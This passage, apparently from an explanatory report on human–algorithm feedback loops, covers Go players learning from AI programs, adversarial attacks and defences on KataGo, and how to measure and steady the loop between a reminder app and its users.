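| Shorten their own trips | 4.6% shorter | 0.7% longer | 1.0% shorter |
| Shorten everyone's trips | 23.1% longer | 0.3% shorter | 7.1% longer |
| Lengthen the drivers' trips | 36.3% longer | 5.4% longer | 15.1% longer |

Vehicles rewarded for shortening everyone's trips made the average trip longer, probably because one vehicle's choice hardly changes the average, so each vehicle's reward barely depended on its own choice. Rerunning the day without a vehicle avoids this problem. Vehicles rewarded for slowing the drivers down slowed them more when the drivers could respond, so adaptation does not always protect people.

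The vehicles' predictions mostly became more accurate and steadier in the last phase, which suggests that behavior was settling but does not prove it. The results also depend on an assumed rule for how drivers learn. In this model, as in the one with two routes, drivers learn only about the routes they take, whereas people with navigation apps can also see travel times for other routes. All six studies come from one research group, and none measured real drivers.

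### What Go players learned from programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would have played its famous move 37. Lee won a later game with an equally surprising move.

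In 2017 a newer version, AlphaGo Master, beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later. AlphaGo Zero had learned entirely by playing against itself. A program trained this way does not respond to changes in human play, because its training includes no human games.

People did respond to the programs. *Computers and chess masters* summarises research by Choi and co-authors, who found that the quality of human moves had been fairly stable until a free program of the new kind appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve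 significantly, while their peers with access did. The programs therefore probably caused the improvement.

Shin and co-authors (2023) found that people played more new moves after superhuman Go programs appeared, and that these new moves were associated with better decisions. People's moves also increasingly matched those a program would choose. Both can be true because a move copied from a program can be new to human play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a 2025 study with human games up to 2024, reports that amateurs and professionals have improved noticeably with AI tutors.

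### A weakness that people could exploit

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. They blocked it with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attack lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version.

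The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

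One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from game records and used it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several more strong programs. The attacking program itself loses even to amateurs.

### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers had it play a small share of its training games from positions in which this attack was under way. They later added other positions that online players had discovered, so people's discoveries now affected the program. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version released in May 2023, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it started winning again.

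In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two further defences. For one defence, they retrained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. The table shows how well the ring attack worked after the attacker had adapted to each version.

| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
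| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

These rates cannot be read as a simple trend, because the attackers had different amounts of training and KataGo searched more deeply in the last two rows. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack on the December 2023 version, which leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

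The other defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached professional strength but was also vulnerable to the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never learn to handle such rings.

### Is it a cycle, an arms race or neither?

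*Synthetic Counteradaptation* presents the history of Go as a chain in which AlphaGo introduces a new move, Lee adapts to it, and people then learn the ring attack, which beats programs of AlphaGo's strength. Lee did respond to AlphaGo, but the ring attack came from training against a different program and was not a response to Lee's move. Human play improved after 2017, but that adaptation was also one-sided, because people learned from programs that did not learn from them.

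After 2022, attackers and KataGo's developers did respond to each other. Matches between versions from different times can show whether the contest is a cycle or an arms race. In a cycle, a new version would lose to an old attack that an earlier version had learned to stop, while in an arms race, new versions would keep beating all the old attacks.

Tseng and colleagues played the versions from their nine rounds against each other. When KataGo examined at least 16 positions per move, each new version of it typically beat all earlier attackers, and each new attacker generally beat all earlier versions of KataGo, as in an arms race. Cycles are possible in principle, because KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker and the attacker beats KataGo. But KataGo's training data included games from all previous rounds, which probably kept it from losing its earlier defences.

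An arms race makes lasting progress only if new attacks become harder to find, and the evidence on this is mixed. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker without using any of the intermediate versions, and it won 81% of games against the final version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final version. When KataGo examined more positions per move, however, the final version was harder to beat than the 2022 version.

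These matches were between programs, so they do not show whether people are also in an arms race with KataGo. Researchers could test this by giving similar groups of expert players the same number of practice hours against each new version. If the players' win rates fell from version to version, the defences would be getting better against people. If an old trick started working again, the contest would be at least partly cyclical. Another group could practise against a copy of KataGo that never changes. If the players' strategies developed in the same way against both, KataGo's retraining would have had little influence on how people play.

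## How can one tell which way a loop will go, and how can it be steadied?

Comparing a retrained Go program with a frozen copy would show how much the retraining affects people. The same method, changing one side on purpose and watching the other, works for any loop. To forecast where its own loop is heading, a company can list who reacts to what, measure each reaction this way, multiply the results to get the loop gain, and check the forecast against the record of what people and the program did.

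Suppose a language-learning app sends each user about 10 reminders a week, and users open half of them. Users ignore a larger share of reminders when they got more the week before, and the program sends more when users opened a larger share the week before. Both sides adjust fully within a week. A real loop may have more than two parts. For example, if phones hide notifications from apps that people ignore, the phone's software is a third part.

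### Measuring the loop gain

The company can measure the program's reaction without involving any users. Its engineers feed the program records in which the share opened is 4 percentage points higher, and the program schedules 2 more reminders, so the program's slope is 0.5 reminders per percentage point.

Measuring how users react takes an experiment, like the paired trials a machine used to estimate people's response slopes in the cursor game. The company sends 12 reminders a week to 1,000 randomly chosen users and 10 a week to another 1,000. In the second week, the first group opens 44% of its reminders and the second opens 50%, so the slope is −3 percentage points per additional weekly reminder.

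The loop gain is −3 × 0.5 = −1.5, so each disturbance comes back reversed and 1.5 times as large. The table shows what happens after a week in which users open 4 points more than usual.

| Week | Reminders | Share opened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 54% |
| 1 | 12 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 44% |
| 3 | 7 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 | 59% |
| 5 | 14.5 | 50% |
| 6 | 10 | 36.5% |

The company can steady this loop by moving less than two thirds of the way to the program's recommended number each week. This limit comes from the step-size threshold for loops with a negative gain. If the company moves halfway, disturbances shrink by about 13% per week.

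Suppose instead that the program sent more reminders when people ignored them, with a slope of −0.5. The gain would be +1.5, and the number of reminders would keep rising while the share opened kept falling, however small the steps. To stop this, the company would have to make the program react less, such as with a slope of −0.3, which would lower the gain to 0.9.

### How the measurements can mislead

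If each reminder has an independent chance of being opened, the 95% confidence interval for the loop gain runs from about −1.8 to −1.2 with 1,000 users in each group, and from about −2.5 to −0.5 with 100. With only 100 users in each group, the company could not tell whether the loop was stable. The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest because users differ.

Ordinary records can't replace the experiment. In every week of the table, either the number of reminders or the share opened is at its usual level, so the two show almost no correlation within the same week, even though each affects the other.

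People's reactions can also change after the company has measured them. If users grow more irritable and their slope goes from −3 to −5, the gain becomes −2.5, and moving half of the way each week no longer steadies the loop. Moving a quarter of the way would still work until the gain reached −4. The same problem arises in brain–machine interfaces, where, according to *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces*, feedback alters the brain signals that the decoder has learned to read. It is therefore safer to repeat the measurement from time to time and to take smaller steps than the latest estimate requires.

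### Checking the record

The company can plot reminders sent against the share opened and count how often the path circles the average, as researchers did for rock-paper-scissors. Circling alone does not show that a loop is unstable, because chance can keep a stable loop circling, as it probably did in those experiments. A better test is to deliberately disturb one group of users and see whether its swings fade compared with those of a group left alone.

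To test for sensitivity to starting conditions, the company can give two similar groups their own copies of the program and start one at 10 reminders and the other at 11. If the groups settle at different levels, the loop has more than one stable point. If their levels keep changing within the same range but soon become unrelated, the loop may be chaotic. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) reports that the decoder's learning rate affected performance but its starting point did not.

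A lasting trend suggests drift, but only if it shows up in averages over whole cycles. Even these averages can mislead when the stakes vary with the day or the season. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, prove that average play can then fail to approach the equilibrium, even if the equilibrium stays fixed. For example, if the stakes are always high during the same part of each cycle of play, play moves through that part quickly and spends longer in the rest, which pulls the average towards the rest. Average payoffs are more reliable, because in two-player games with finitely many actions they still approach the average of the equilibrium payoffs.

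### Looking ahead

Some loops cycle because both sides react to where the other is now, not to where it is going. The simplest example is a game in which one player chooses a number x and wants the product xy to be small, while the other chooses y and wants it to be large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.1·y(t)

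y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.1·x(t)

Squaring and adding the two equations shows that the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.01 each step. The distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, about half a percent per step, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large.

The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, adds a trial step. Both players work out where an ordinary step would take them, measure their slopes there, and use those slopes to move from their current position. From x = 1 and y = 0, the trial step leads to x = 1 and y = 0.1. The slopes at that point move the players to x = 0.99 and y = 0.1, which is 0.995 from the equilibrium. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that a step of size η multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, the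 distance shrinks by about half a percent per step, and after 1,000 steps 0.7% of the original distance is left.

People can't take a trial step and then undo it. Optimistic updates avoid the need for one by assuming that the other side will keep moving as it just did:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.1·[2y(t) − y(t−1)]

y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.1·[2x(t) − x(t−1)]

In the long run, this also shrinks the distance by about half a percent per step. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) proves convergence at a similarly steady rate in harmonic games, where the players' gains from switching balance out, as in matching pennies.

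Gidel and colleagues tested such methods on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Standard scores for image quality improved by 4–6% over an earlier system. Both players were programs that could compute their own slopes, whereas a person usually sees only a noisy result. Noise makes the known guarantees much weaker. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) notes that with exact slopes, the amount players could still gain by switching to their best responses can shrink as 1/t, so halving it takes twice as many rounds. Its own method needs only noisy payoffs and the opponent's actions, but halving the gain takes four times as many rounds. For learners with noisy slopes, *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*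 (2025) cites a best rate of T^(−1/7), at which halving the gain takes 128 times as many rounds.

### What one side can do alone

A company can change its program's update rule but not its users'. Suppose only the player who chooses y looks ahead, responding to where x will be after its next ordinary step. The arithmetic is then the same as if the players took turns. Gidel and colleagues prove that turn-taking keeps play within a bounded distance of the equilibrium but never brings it there, so play keeps cycling instead of spiralling outward.

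The player who looks ahead can make up for the other's lack of foresight by looking twice as far. If y responds to where x would be after two steps, which is 0.2·y below its current value, the distance again shrinks by about half a percent per step. To do this with people, the company has to estimate how fast they move. In this game the method still works if the estimate is somewhat too low, but fails if it is less than half the true speed.

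### Staying close to a reference strategy

Another way to stop a cycle is to penalise each player for moving away from a fixed reference strategy (regularisation). The exploration term in Q-learning has this effect, with an even mix of actions as the reference. In the game with payoff xy, suppose the references are x = 1 and y = 0, and each player's payoff is reduced by ½τ times the squared distance from its reference. With τ = 0.1 and steps of 0.1, the distance to a resting point shrinks by half a percent per step.

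However, that resting point is x ≈ 0.01 and y ≈ 0.10, not the equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* notes that, in general, regularisation gives fast convergence, but on a modified game. A weaker penalty reduces the bias, but if τ is below about 0.05, play spirals outwards again unless the steps are smaller too. The players can also move the reference to the new resting point and start again. In this game, each move cuts the distance from the equilibrium to about a tenth of what it was.

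If the penalty applies only to the player who chooses y, τ must be above 0.1 to steady the game. With τ = 0.2 and a reference of y = 1, the game settles at y = 0 and x = −0.2. The penalised player ends up at its equilibrium action, while the other player is displaced. This happens because x stops moving only when y is zero, and x must then offset the penalty that pulls y towards 1. If a company regularises its own program, the resulting bias may therefore appear in its users' behaviour.

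### Retraining less often

Retraining less often can make a loop less stable. Suppose the app's users get annoyed gradually, moving a third of the way towards their full response each week. With weekly updates, disturbances shrink to about 71% of their previous size each week, because the users' slow reaction has the same effect as a small step. If the company updated every two months, users would almost finish reacting between updates, and each swing would be about 1.4 times as large as the one before.

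A one-week experiment would miss this because it would find a slope of −1 instead of −3, and so a loop gain of only −0.5. Waiting helps if the company also takes smaller steps. If it moved 40% of the way and waited until users had finished adjusting, it would reach the resting point in a single update. Taking turns also prevents a person and a program from both switching formats at once and still not matching, as in the form-filling game.

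Brain–machine interfaces offer some evidence on whether the machine should adapt at all. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) shows that, under its model's assumptions, a decoder that adapts along with the user cannot do better than the best fixed decoder paired with a user who learns optimally. But designers have to find that decoder in advance. *The Cybathlon BCI race* (Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues, 2018) describes how two people with tetraplegia trained for an international competition using a system in which both user and machine learned. The two users achieved the best performances there, according to EPFL's *Humans and machines learn together to win a competition*. With only two users, the study cannot show how they would have done with a fixed decoder.

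A company can also choose at random among its past models. This makes the mixture of models stable, but people's outcomes may still change from round to round.

### Limiting the policies an AI may use

Chasnov and colleagues conclude from the cursor experiments that limits on algorithms may be necessary when a machine's goals conflict with people's. In their third experiment, the machine used policies of the form m = Lh, so a person could always get the same cost by choosing h = 0, whatever L was. The machine's policy steered people to that point, which means no other policy of this form could have left them worse off. A limit that kept L at 1 would have lowered their cost from 0.096 to 0.080.

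A broader ban could leave people worse off. If the machine had been allowed only to adjust its action slowly, play would have ended at the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for the person than being steered. Forbidding machines to test how people respond would also be unwise, because helpful machines and companies that measure their loop gain need the same kind of test. A regulator would have to find out whose outcome a machine optimizes, which is harder than inspecting its tests.

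### Changing the score or the payoffs

A designer can also change what the players are rewarded for. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) does this for two populations of programs that evolve against each other. Selection normally favours programs that beat their current opponents, whose strategies keep changing. The paper's method instead bases up to 90% of a program's score on its result against a stored opponent, the "marker", and the rest on its results against current opponents. The marker's weight falls towards 50% for programs that beat it but do badly against current opponents. The method replaces the marker only after the population has done well for several generations.

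A controller adjusts the score used for learning but leaves the game's own payoffs unchanged. It uses a rough substitute for divergence, which measures whether nearby states of play spread apart or draw together, and aims to make them draw together.

The table shows how far play ended from equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors and larger games of the same kind, measured by KL divergence (zero means an exact match).

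| Actions | With the method | Same learner without it | Optimistic gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.088 | 0.000005 |
| 100 | 0.0043 | 0.0122 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0108 | 0.0114 | 0.0112 |

All the players in these tests were simulated. The method clearly helped when they had 3 or 100 actions, though optimistic updates did better than the method with 3. With 1,000 actions, it made little difference. In two coordination games, the learner reliably reached the target equilibrium both with and without the method, so those games provide no evidence that the method helped. Optimistic updates reached the target in only 60% of runs, which shows that a rule that stops cycles does not necessarily pick the better of two equilibria.

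*Game Dynamics Structure Controlled by Design* (Wang, 2022) reports an experiment by researchers in China that adjusted people's actual payoffs to control how their choices cycled. Groups of six students played a game with five strategies. After each round, a computer rewarded those who had used one particular strategy and taxed everyone to fund the reward. The amounts depended on the group's current mix of strategies and were zero at the equilibrium, so the equilibrium did not move. The pattern of cycling changed roughly as predicted, with correlations between theory and behaviour of 0.74 and 0.77 in the two versions. Each correlation rests on ten measurements, of which only six can vary independently, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance tests suggest. The measurements are also scaled to the same total size, so they cannot show whether the cycles became weaker.

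In *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2024) used a similar reward and tax with 30 students playing a game with two equilibria. At some settings, groups moved towards an even mix of the first three strategies and kept cycling around it. At others, they moved towards an even mix of the last two, and the cycles disappeared. The researchers compared the curves with theory by eye and reported no statistical tests, but the groups moved in the predicted direction at all five settings.

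### Paying people whose payoffs are unknown

Designing such payments requires knowing what the players want. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that a designer who can observe and pay no-regret learners can work out their payoffs and then steer them to a chosen equilibrium. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) use a form of repeated halving to estimate payoff differences in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. Suppose a player prefers action A to B by 0.3. The player switches to B for a payment of 0.5, stays with A for 0.25, and switches for 0.375, so the difference is between 0.25 and 0.375.

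The average payment per round in their method eventually approaches zero, because the player needs little incentive to stay at an equilibrium. But the guaranteed rate is slow, since halving the average can take 256 times as many rounds. Yorulmaz and Başar tested the method in simulations of a coordination game and a simplified form of poker. A company that can't pay people may be able to steer them through its own actions, but according to *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), it must first learn their payoffs, which is the difficult part.

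### When people respond to the remedy

A person who understood the halving method could cheat it. They could refuse every payment below 0.9, so that the designer believed they strongly preferred A, and then collect 0.9 for a switch that cost them 0.3. The theorems rule this out by assuming that players keep their regret low in each situation the designer sets up. People do not always behave that way. In the Cournot experiments, many accepted lower profits at first to teach a program to back down.

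Users can also try to manipulate a program that adjusts in smaller steps. Those who want fewer reminders might ignore all of them for a week. If the program moves only a quarter of the way toward what their behavior suggests, they have to keep ignoring reminders for longer, which discourages the tactic but also makes the program slower to respond to a sincere complaint.

A company can reduce the incentive to cheat by measuring responses in one group and applying the results to another, so that nobody's behaviour affects their own terms. This works less well if users coordinate, as the couriers did when they refused low offers until the platform retrained its model.

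### When the steady state is a bad one

The experiment with two equilibria shows that a loop can become steadier while leaving people worse off. By the game's payoff table, players average 0.67 points per opponent at the equilibrium they cycled around, and 0.50 at the one where the cycles disappeared. The reward and tax cancel out across the group, so they don't make up the difference.

A company can also steady a loop by making it harder for people to react. If the app hid the button that mutes reminders, the users' slope might change from −3 to −1. The loop gain would then be −0.5 and the swings would die out, but users would be no happier with the reminders. Without the swings, the company would also have less evidence that something was wrong.

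Measures of stability therefore cannot show whether a remedy has helped people. The language app could test its users' vocabulary after three months and compare their scores with those of a randomly chosen group that received no reminders. If both groups had learned the same amount, the company would have steadied a loop that did not help its users learn more words.
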